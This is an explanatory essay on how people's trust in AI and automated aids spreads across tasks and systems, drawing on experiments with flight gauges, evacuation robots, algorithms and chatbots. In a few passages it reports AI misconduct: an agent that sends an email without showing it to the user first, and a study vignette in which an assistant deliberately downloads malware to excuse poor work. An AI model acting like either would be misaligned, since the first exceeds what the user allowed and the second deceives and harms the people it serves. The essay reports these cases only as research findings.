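The Ability Model makes most sense if the user thinks of the AI as a single agent with one level of ability. Many people may think this way, since the trivia players studied by Kelly and colleagues expected an AI to perform more evenly across topics than a person. This belief can persist even after a lot of experience. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who holds it will eventually use AI either for everything or for nothing, even when it would be best to use it for only some tasks. Once she sees the AI beat humans at one task, she concludes that it has more ability than they do, and so must beat them at the other tasks too.

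They tested this with 117 people who made 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the human was right 78 per cent of the time on easy ones and 23 per cent on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, using the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones would therefore give 72 per cent right answers, compared with 66 per cent from using the AI for everything.

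Half the participants saw an AI with a name, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" with no human features. After all 60 choices, 34 per cent of those who saw the humanlike AI chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw the black box. This is the clearest experimental evidence that presentation affects how broadly people rely on an AI. The groups were small, though, and because the two versions differed in several ways, the result doesn't show which feature mattered.

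People can also trust a single agent more for some tasks than for others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 for finding a deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission, but 3.10 for writing and sending an email to a professor. All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first. On average, they rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

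The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so their lower trust may partly reflect the quality of the work. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. Trust rose back to 3.95 in the next task, which suggests that an unwelcome action in one task did little lasting damage, although no group did the later tasks without first seeing that action. The students gave their ratings after seeing each task done, while Biswas and colleagues measured what people expected beforehand. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general belief in an agent's competence but decide task by task how much freedom to give it.

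That distinction does little to protect the woman with the painkiller, because the chatbot only gives her advice. The students were comfortable with advice, even on an assignment where a mistake could have been serious, because they could check it before acting. She can also check the dose, but she has to read the leaflet to do so.

The difference between a cover letter and a medicine may not make her cautious either. A pharmacist could tell her in seconds how many tablets are safe, so the question may look much easier than things she has already seen the chatbot do. If it has summarised a long tenancy agreement that she couldn't follow herself, she might feel sure it can answer this too. She would have less reason to think so if the medical answers came from a separate tool with its own name, but Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test whether the number of tools people thought they were using mattered.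 They varied only how human the AI seemed.

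## Whether trust spreads as readily as distrust

If the woman in the payslip example took her painkiller question to a separate medical tool, she would have to decide whether her experience with the chatbot was any guide to the tool. Pilots and drivers face a similar problem, because cockpits and cars contain many automatic aids, and some work better than others.

An operator with *component-specific trust* trusts each automated aid separately, while one with *system-wide trust* has a single level of trust for all of them. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, but a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automatic systems. Like this example, most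 of the research starts with a failure, whereas overgeneralized trust starts with a success.

### One bad gauge among several

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to watch two gauges for faults while doing a tracking task that imitated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, rather than learning to trust one aid more than the other.

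With only two gauges, the worse aid was half of the system, so it may have been reasonable to let it affect the overall impression. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) mentions this limit and describes two later experiments that addressed it. In the first, Stephen Rice and Kasha Geels used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the flying task, in case people had judged the aids as one only because they were busy. The imperfect aid still reduced people's reliance on the others. In the second experiment, one of eight aids was unreliable, and the effect appeared again. It was stronger when the bad aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults.

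Rice and Geels's participants treated the aids as a single system even when they had accurate, detailed information about each one, according to Winter, Rice and Reid in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70 or 100 per cent of the time. Information and feedback improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. These experiments are therefore evidence about reliance as well as stated trust.

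### Oxygen masks and landing gear

Winter and colleagues asked 98 people in Europe to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had blamed an automation failure. Everyone then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screen. Those who had read about the failure trusted all five less, and in most cases the drop was nearly as large for the unrelated devices as for the masks.

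Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 people in the United States, and ran another with 120 people who imagined a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Trust in the other devices fell in both. But it fell much more for some devices than for others, which shouldn't happen if people have only one level of trust for the whole vehicle. Passengers and drivers seem to have trusted everything less after the failure while still distinguishing between the parts.

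Some of this distrust may be sensible, since an airline that maintains its oxygen masks badly may also neglect its landing gear. A similar loss of trust in the video screen is harder to justify. In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice found that after reading about the masks, their 392 participants in the United States and India also had less trust in the pilot, the flight attendants and even the airline's chief executive.

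Emotion appears to be part of the explanation. Mehta and Rice found that people's feelings statistically accounted for some of the link between the failure and their trust. Rice and colleagues found that people who generally felt more negative when automated devices failed lost more trust in the devices that hadn't failed. This tendency explained about a fifth of the variation in that loss, while age, income and knowledge of automation did not predict it. If distrust spreads because a failure is upsetting, trust may not spread in the same way, since people rarely feel happy just because a device works.

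### Fighter pilots who told the drones apart

Experienced operators may be better at keeping their trust in each machine separate. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues, who put 13 current and retired US Air Force fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones, and in four of the missions one drone was unreliable. The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others.

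Mator and Piper describe the design in more detail in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. The faulty drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilots chose one drone to attack a ground target, so the researchers could measure reliance as well as ratings. In some missions, the drones came from two differently named models, which might have helped pilots tell good drones from bad ones, but Dolan reports that this made no significant difference.

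Lyons and colleagues suggest that expertise enabled the pilots to judge each drone separately. That is plausible, but no novices flew the same missions, and the task may have made the distinction easier. The pilots could see which drone had fallen behind, and someone told them if they missed it. Keller and Rice's participants had to work out each aid's reliability from a series of recommendations. The drone's error was also mild, and it corrected itself.

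The sample is too small to rule out system-wide trust among pilots. With 13 people, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without a faulty drone has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in trust only if the fall is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication with other groups. Even if it is replicated, it may not apply to most chatbot users, who are more like the airline passengers than the pilots because they can't see that a dose is wrong the way a pilot can see a drone leave formation.

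### From one AI to all of them

Distrust can also spread between unrelated AI systems. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied this in a survey experiment with several algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. This seemed to happen partly because the bad performance weakened their belief in what humans and AI can achieve together.

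*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people on failures in government services. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care hours had been cut from 56 to 32 a week. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

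People may expect algorithms to make more mistakes whether or not they read the news story. Longoni and colleagues didn't include a group that read about a success or a group that read no story, so they couldn't measure how much the failure changed expectations. But two of their other studies suggest that people generalize more about algorithms because they think algorithms are alike. In a study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing the same job (4.46). Knowing more about AI didn't reduce the effect.

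In the second study, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that different contractors trained the algorithms used by different states, and that the algorithms had very little in common. The expected likelihood of an error by the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person. This shows that people can treat AI systems separately when they have a reason to, but a subtler reminder might not work, because the researchers practically told participants not to generalize.

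Failures also made people less willing to use the service. In a study of 201 parents and expectant parents, some read about a faulty algorithm and others read about a faulty official. The first group was less inclined to apply for family benefits calculated by another algorithm than the second was to apply for benefits calculated by another official, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. The expectation of errors explained only 0.31 points of this gap, so most of it had some other cause, perhaps a dislike of having an algorithm decide at all.

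Bad conduct by one AI also affects how people judge others. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work so it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to do various immoral things.

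In the first of two studies, with 720 people, a chatbot assistant's misconduct raised this rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93. A human assistant's misconduct raised it for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the two increases did not differ significantly. The second study, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, but when Ezal was human, the rating for humans in general hardly changed (4.05 and 4.15).

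Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard because one AI's misconduct damaged the reputation of all AIs, while one person's misconduct didn't damage that of humanity. Even after reading about the bad AI, participants still thought humans in general were more likely than AIs to behave immorally. The misconduct raised the immorality rating of the AI responsible, called Ezal, by 2.79 points and that of AIs in general by 1.10, about two-fifths as much. These ratings concern moral trust, and participants did not judge whether other AIs would be good at their jobs.

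### When the news is good

If people judged each aid by the average of the set, good aids would raise trust in a bad one as surely as it lowered trust in them. For example, if one aid is right 70 per cent of the time and the others are always right, an operator who expects every aid to perform at the average would trust the first too much and the others too little.

| Number of aids | Expected reliability of every aid | Undertrust in each perfect aid | Overtrust in the faulty aid |
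|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

With system-wide trust, the more good aids there are, the more the operator overtrusts the bad one. For someone whose chatbot is excellent at most things but poor at pharmacology, this is more worrying than a loss of trust in good aids. Yet Rice and colleagues and Winter and colleagues describe the gauge experiments almost entirely in terms of how a bad aid lowers trust in good ones. Researchers could measure how much good aids raise trust in a bad one by comparing how often people accept a 70 per cent reliable aid's advice when the other aids are perfect and when they are equally poor.

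There is some direct evidence that increased trust can spread. In *Multi-device trust transfer*, Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022) found that people who watched one device complete a task successfully came to trust other devices more. The similarity of the devices made no difference. The transfer was weaker when each device had its own on-screen character than when a single character moved from one device to the next. Giving a medical tool its own identity might therefore make the woman less inclined to trust it just because her chatbot has done well.

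That experiment shows that one device's success can increase trust in others, but its results for successes can't show whether distrust would have spread further after a failure. There is even less evidence on good conduct. Manoli and colleagues compared bad acts only with neutral ones and left good acts to future research. They cite studies of contact between human groups, in which a good experience with one member often improves opinions of the whole group. If people see AIs as alike, one chatbot's refusal to forge a payslip could similarly improve their opinion of rival chatbots.

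Studies outside this line of research suggest that good conduct would raise trust less than bad conduct would lower it. In Stellar and Willer's larger experiment, bad private conduct changed ratings of a man's job competence about 2.2 times as much as good conduct did. Vafa and colleagues found that a language model's wrong answers were about 1.4 times as likely as its right ones to change people's beliefs about how it would do on other questions. Neither study tested whether trust spreads from one machine to another, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

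The scales used in these experiments may exaggerate the difference. Winter and colleagues' passengers already had high trust in the aircraft when nothing went wrong, which left more room for trust to fall than to rise. In Manoli and colleagues' second study, AIs' rating for immoral behaviour started at 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a good act could have lowered it by at most 1.51 points, while a bad one could have raised it by as much as 4.49.

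A rational observer would also react more to a failure if she expected success. Suppose she expects an aid to be right 90 per cent of the time, and believes this as firmly as if she had seen it give nine right answers out of ten. Under the updating rule that Biswas and colleagues used as their benchmark, one more right answer should raise her estimate to 10/11, or about 91 per cent, while one wrong answer should lower it to 9/11, or about 82 per cent. The failure has roughly nine times the effect of the success, and any spread to other aids should differ accordingly, even if she has no bias against bad news.

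But she should also expect nine successes for every failure. After nine more right answers and one wrong one, her estimate would be 18/20, or 90%, which is where it started. A single failure can therefore lower trust far more than a single success raises it, and trust can still grow over time if the system performs better than she expected.

Trust can also grow, with less justification, when failures are hard to see. The dropped oxygen masks and the lagging drone were obvious failures, and Longoni and colleagues told participants outright that the algorithm had erred. But a chatbot sounds the same whether the dose it names is right or wrong. If the woman counts every fluent, unchallenged answer as a success, she may see almost no failures, and the stronger effect of bad news will do little to limit her trust.

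## Why people followed a faulty robot in a simulated fire

Obvious failures usually lower trust, as the dropped oxygen masks did. In one well-known experiment, though, people watched a robot lose its way and minutes later followed its directions out of a building that seemed to be on fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech describe the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They recorded which way people went, so the experiment provides evidence about reliance, the last step from what a user sees to what she does.

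### The walk, the smoke and the two exits

The participants, most of them students, agreed to follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there. The researchers said they would test how well people understood the article and how well the robot could guide them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The researchers did not mention an emergency.

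In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each person to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. With some people, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the person was inside the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The person opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

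In the main experiment, the robot had led 13 people straight to the room and 13 by a roundabout route, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. All 26 then went the way the robot pointed. Robinette had expected people not to trust the robot enough, as Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports.

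The figure of 26 out of 26 leaves out some participants. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that two others stayed in the room. Counting the two who stayed, 26 of 28 people followed the robot.

Another 16 people took part in exploratory versions with worse failures. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, the robot made its mistake during the emergency by pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 people, and Larson's *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots* gives counts for the dark room. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

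| Version | People | Followed the robot | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Roundabout route to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Broken or immobilised robot | 10 | 9 | 1 left by the marked exit |
| Robot pointed to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 waited with the robot, 2 left by the marked exit |

Only two of the six people directed to the dark room went in, whereas 35 of the 36 people in the other versions followed the robot. The difference is large, though the groups were tiny. The only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself.

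### Reliance without a good first impression

People who had seen the robot get lost followed it in the simulated fire as often as those it had guided well. Something other than good performance must therefore have been enough to make people rely on it, so this is not a simple case of overgeneralized trust. The researchers were surprised that a bad experience did not lower reliance.

Even so, 13 people are too few to show that the bad experience had no effect. If one person in ten would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it get lost, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about a quarter of the time. If one in four would refuse, all 13 would follow it only about 2 per cent of the time. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

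It is also debatable whether the 26 people were wrong to follow the robot. It pointed to a real exit, and there was smoke in the hallway. Evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, according to Wagner's slides, and this can cause deadly crowding. A robot that directs people to a less familiar exit could save lives, and participants may have thought this one knew something about the fire that they didn't. The dark room is a clearer case of overtrust because it had no visible way out.

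A person can also lose trust in a robot and still follow it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the way she came in is safe. Before the detour, she gives the robot a 95 per cent chance of leading her to safety, and afterwards 70 per cent. She trusts the robot less, but it still seems the better choice. If she then saw other people leaving by the way she came in, and raised her estimate for that route to 80 per cent, the same loss of trust would change her decision. Counting who followed the robot therefore misses any loss of trust that doesn't change a person's decision.

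### When people gave up on the robot

Earlier simulations had given a very different result. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments in which people were asked to find their way out of a virtual office building twice. Before each attempt, they chose whether to use a robot guide. A good robot could reach the exit within 30 seconds. A faulty one either took about 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

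The first experiment offered a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and disappeared after 90. Of 60 people who had used a faulty robot on their first attempt, 42 chose it again, although only 24 said they trusted it. Seven said its help was better than none, and others were curious. Of 30 people who had used a good robot, 25 chose it again. One failure therefore greatly reduced stated trust but had no clear effect on whether people chose the robot again.

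The second experiment replaced the bonus with a simulated emergency in which participants had 60 seconds to escape. Of the 60 people who had used a faulty robot, 31 chose it again, compared with 29 of the 30 who had used a good one, and trust fell along with reliance.

The instructions may have encouraged people to abandon the faulty robot by showing that a bad guide was worse than none. Participants in the emergency version had seen examples stating that people with a bad guide typically died, while about half of those without a robot survived. The people in the smoky hallway did not receive this information.

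The failures also differed in how much they revealed about the robot's ability to guide an evacuation. In the virtual emergency, the robot failed at one evacuation, and people then decided whether to use it for another. In the smoke experiment, the robot had got lost on an ordinary walk, which is weaker evidence about whether it could find the fire exits. Soh and colleagues found that a household robot's performance on one task changed people's trust in it more for similar tasks than for different ones.

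### A crowd running the other way

Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, came closer to the smoke experiment by having the robot make its mistake before the emergency. They recruited 480 people to follow a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a figure-of-eight detour. Then an emergency began with a 40-second countdown. The robot either led the person towards an exit or stayed in place and pointed to the next robot in a chain. Half the participants also saw a crowd running the other way, towards an equally distant exit. The table shows the percentage of people who followed the robot.

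| Situation in the emergency | After a direct route | After a detour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75 | 60 |
| Robot leads, crowd runs the other way | 45 | 12 |
| Robot points, no crowd | 27 | 19 |
| Robot points, crowd runs the other way | 2 | 3 |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, the detour lowered the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could be chance. With a crowd, the detour lowered the share by 33 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. We would expect this if people compare the robot with the alternative. The crowd makes the other exit look safer, so losing trust in the robot is more likely to change someone's decision.

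These results suggest that people in simulations sometimes forgive a robot's mistakes. The results differ more from those of the smoke experiment in how many people followed a robot that had made no mistakes. The real robot pointed instead of leading, and all 13 people who had seen it navigate well went where it pointed. In the virtual office, only 27 per cent followed a pointing robot with an equally good record. The comparison is rough, because the virtual robot pointed to another robot and the real one pointed towards an exit.

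A robot's physical presence alone is not enough to make people follow it, though it might make them more willing. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes another team's experiment in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a physical robot's guidance.

### Authority, pressure and doubt

Larson reports that participants in the smoke experiment saw the robot as an authority figure and said afterward that they had trusted it because of its "emergency guide" sign. People can be wrong about their own reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were about the lecturer. The virtual emergency robot also had a sign saying it was an evacuation robot, yet about half of the people it failed stopped relying on it. A label may therefore make people more likely to follow a robot, but it does not make them follow it regardless of what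 it has done.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, provide a more direct test. They used the virtual office again, with the detour and the crowd, and gave 240 people one of four messages from the robot. The proportion who followed it was:

- 12 per cent with no message, in the earlier experiment
- 22 per cent when it asked whether they would like to follow it
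- 25 per cent when it added "because I am a robot"
- 32 per cent when it said "because I am an emergency robot"
- 44 per cent when it said "because I know the closest exit"

The robot gained 7 points by calling itself an *emergency* robot rather than just a robot. That difference could easily be chance, and a study would need roughly 700 people in each group to detect it reliably. Asking people to follow seems to have helped about as much, though that difference was not statistically significant either. The most effective message was about the robot's ability at the task, and people had no evidence of that ability beyond the robot's own claim. A much longer explanation worked no better and slowed the evacuation by about 7 seconds.

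This experiment also gives a reason to be careful with people's accounts of what they did. 47 per cent said they chose to use the robot's guidance once the emergency began, but only 31 per cent ended up in the corridor it led to. Some may have started following the robot and then changed their minds.

Time pressure could make people act before they have considered the robot's record. Wagner (2021) writes that people in emergencies tend to be tense, confused and "reactive to the robot without consideration of its performance". But the virtual emergencies also put participants under time pressure, with a countdown, and they often did take the robot's record into account. So if pressure explains the smoke experiment, it must be a kind that a real alarm creates but an on-screen countdown doesn't.

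Wagner's slides offer some support for this idea. Participants reported a noticeable change in how confused they felt, and they were focused on the robot, so few noticed the exit sign. Those who missed the sign did not choose the robot over it. This resembles automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's recommendation instead of checking for themselves. But participants had walked in through the marked doorway minutes earlier, so most presumably knew it was there.

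The timing of a robot's signals also matters. Wagner describes related online experiments in which a robot that had taken a detour apologised, promised to do better or gave people a reason to follow it. About 23 per cent of people trusted it when it spoke soon after the mistake, compared with about 70 per cent when it spoke during the emergency. In the smoke experiment, the robot lit up and pointed just as people had to choose, which may have had a similar effect.

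Participants may also have doubted that the fire was real. They gave it low scores for realism, and anyone who thought it was a drill would have seen little risk in following the robot. Under Lee and See's definition of trust, that person would be relying on the robot without trusting it, because they would not feel vulnerable. Doubt can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who feel safe still need a reason to follow a robot. The people in the virtual office knew they were safe, and many of them still abandoned it.

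One such reason is that they thought the experimenters wanted them to. They had agreed at the start to follow the robot, and the researchers suggested that some people may have followed it out of politeness or to complete the experiment. The versions with a broken or immobilised robot are some evidence against this. An experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, which should have released them from any duty to obey it, yet nine of the ten in those versions still followed it. But they could have assumed that someone had repaired it or that the breakdown was part of the test.

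### A crisis in virtual reality

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed an experiment to rule out the idea that people follow a robot because they think they have to. Participants wear a virtual-reality headset and tour a university building with a robot. The robot tells them they can go anywhere and lets them explore for two minutes. It says they may leave by any exit, then asks them to choose one and lead the way out.

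In a second building, the robot makes two navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It recommends hiding, then tries to lead the participant towards a distant exit near the gunman, away from closer exits that other people have used to escape. In a comparison group, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off, so the researchers can see what people would do without its advice, which the smoke experiment could not show.

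Holbrook and colleagues report that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments, but they don't say how many followed the robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that also included a fire, with bystanders collapsing in the smoke. The researchers used virtual reality because, in a physically staged emergency, people who know they are in an experiment may not believe in the danger, and people who do believe in it could panic and hurt themselves.

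Physical follow-ups are scarce. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) filmed 14 people during a robot-guided evacuation for *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, but they used the recordings to predict how evacuees move, which does not explain why people follow the robot.

### Odd requests and a locked door

People have also gone along with questionable robots when there was no emergency. In 2015, Salem and colleagues tested whether a home robot's errors would make people refuse its unusual requests. Robinette and colleagues report that people carried out the requests despite the errors. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, in which a robot sometimes got people to do strange things, even ones that might cause damage.

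Robinette and colleagues thought their virtual evacuees were less forgiving because they were trying to survive. The smoke experiment weakens that explanation, since people there also faced an apparent threat and still forgave the robot. Robinette and colleagues also pointed out that the other two teams had worked in real settings, which fits the smoke result better.

In a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues, a robot asked students who did not know they were in an experiment to let it into secure student housing. The students had recently received security warnings. According to Wagner's slides, 80 per cent opened the door when the robot had an excuse to enter. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

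Those students can't have been trying to please an experimenter they didn't know about, and no alarm was hurrying them. But a student could consider the possibility of a bomb and still think it very unlikely, so letting the robot in does not show that they ignored a danger they believed in. Many people might also have held the door for a human stranger who gave the same excuse. The result is better evidence that people will comply with a robot that has shown them no good conduct than that they trust robots more than people.

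### How role and situation shape reliance

A robot's role can make people rely on it before it has done anything. In Robinette and colleagues' virtual buildings, 85 per cent of people in the bonus experiment and 70 per cent in the emergency chose the robot as their guide before they had seen it work. People in a smoky hallway may assume that somebody put a robot labelled as an emergency guide there to guide them. Law and colleagues suggested something similar about their warehouse robot. Students could also make this kind of assumption when there is a plausible reason for a robot to enter their building.

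The situation affects whether a bad experience changes what people do. Many more people chose not to follow the faulty robot when a crowd offered another way out, or when they already knew that a bad guide was worse than none. In the dark room, people could clearly see the robot's mistake when they had to choose. Practice may also help. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots*, six blind people who used a guide robot in a Tokyo museum over three weeks kept deciding when to follow it and when to act on their own. They were not in an emergency, and they had far longer to learn what the robot could do than people in the simulated fire.

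*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the danger that people will follow a malfunctioning robot as one reason to build robots that keep out of evacuees' way instead of guiding them.

Role and situation could also lead the woman in the payslip example to take the tablets even without the refusal, because a chatbot that answers medical questions is already acting as an adviser. The refusal would matter most if she was unsure whether to read the leaflet.

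## How trust turns into unchecked reliance

The woman could read the leaflet in a minute, and it would probably show her if the dose was wrong. She is less likely to read it if she already feels sure of the chatbot, so the refusal could hurt her by making the leaflet seem unnecessary. Taking the dose on the chatbot's word alone would be automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. If the chatbot recommends too high a dose and she takes it, she makes an error of *commission*, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. Or the dose may suit most people, but the chatbot doesn't mention that the drug reacts badly with one of her other medicines. If she takes it without noticing, she makes an error of *omission*, which means missing a problem the aid didn't flag. Omissions are harder to guard against because there is no particular statement for her to doubt.

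### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on both errors in 1999. They put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

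Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required a button press. The aid announced most events and named the right response, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told students in the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

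On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the aided group did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for wrong instructions comes from subtraction.

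| What the aid did | Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct instructions | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6. They did better relying on it than they would have with no aid, but a student who used its prompts and caught its errors as reliably as the unaided group would have scored about 95.

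These students' stated trust in the aid was too low. They estimated that it was 81 per cent reliable at announcing events, when the actual figure was 94 per cent, and they also underestimated the accuracy of its instructions. Yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, so some of them may have treated watching the gauges as the aid's job.

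The aid in the experiment had no personality and never refused or admitted anything, so it displayed nothing resembling good conduct. Automation bias can therefore arise without any moral impression of the aid.

### How a steady record dulls checking

An operator who has watched an aid work for a while may check it less and less, which researchers call *complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some participants, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

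After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability kept changing. Some people in the constant group had a consistently poor system. Complacency may therefore depend less on how good a system is than on how predictable it seems, so a mediocre chatbot might not keep its users alert.

People whose only task was to watch for malfunctions caught failures efficiently, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used findings like this to argue that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention. On their account, a person with several things to do moves attention away from whatever a machine seems to have covered, and may look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. They concluded that experts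 are susceptible too, and that simple practice does not solve the problem.

This account explains how Skitka's students could rate the aid at 81 per cent and still follow it. Checking a gauge meant looking away from the moving target, and it is tempting to rely on an aid that is usually right when checking takes more work. The account also suggests that the woman is more likely to skip the leaflet if she asks about the painkiller while filling in a rental application than if she is thinking only about the dose.

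### Four weeks with a feeding robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, tracked both trust and checking over a longer imagined period. They asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari holiday while a robot fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, with entertaining videos, and a dull drive to a village where they could find out whether the robot had fed the cat. If it hadn't, they could ask relatives to step in. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, which killed the cat if nobody intervened.

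| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats had died. Someone who checked every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would always have caught the failure in time. The average participant checked nearly that often in the first week but much less often by the third.

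Their beliefs were less obviously unreasonable. By the end of week 3, an average participant had checked about eight times and found the cat fed every time. Under the updating rule that Biswas and colleagues used, someone who began with no firm opinion (as if she had seen one success and one failure) would now expect the robot to work on 90 per cent of days. If failures were independent from day to day, she would put the chance of failure on three particular days in a row at one in a thousand. But a broken machine usually stays broken until someone repairs it, so failures tend to come in runs. Participants may therefore have judged the robot's daily reliability quite well but misjudged the danger of several failures in a row.

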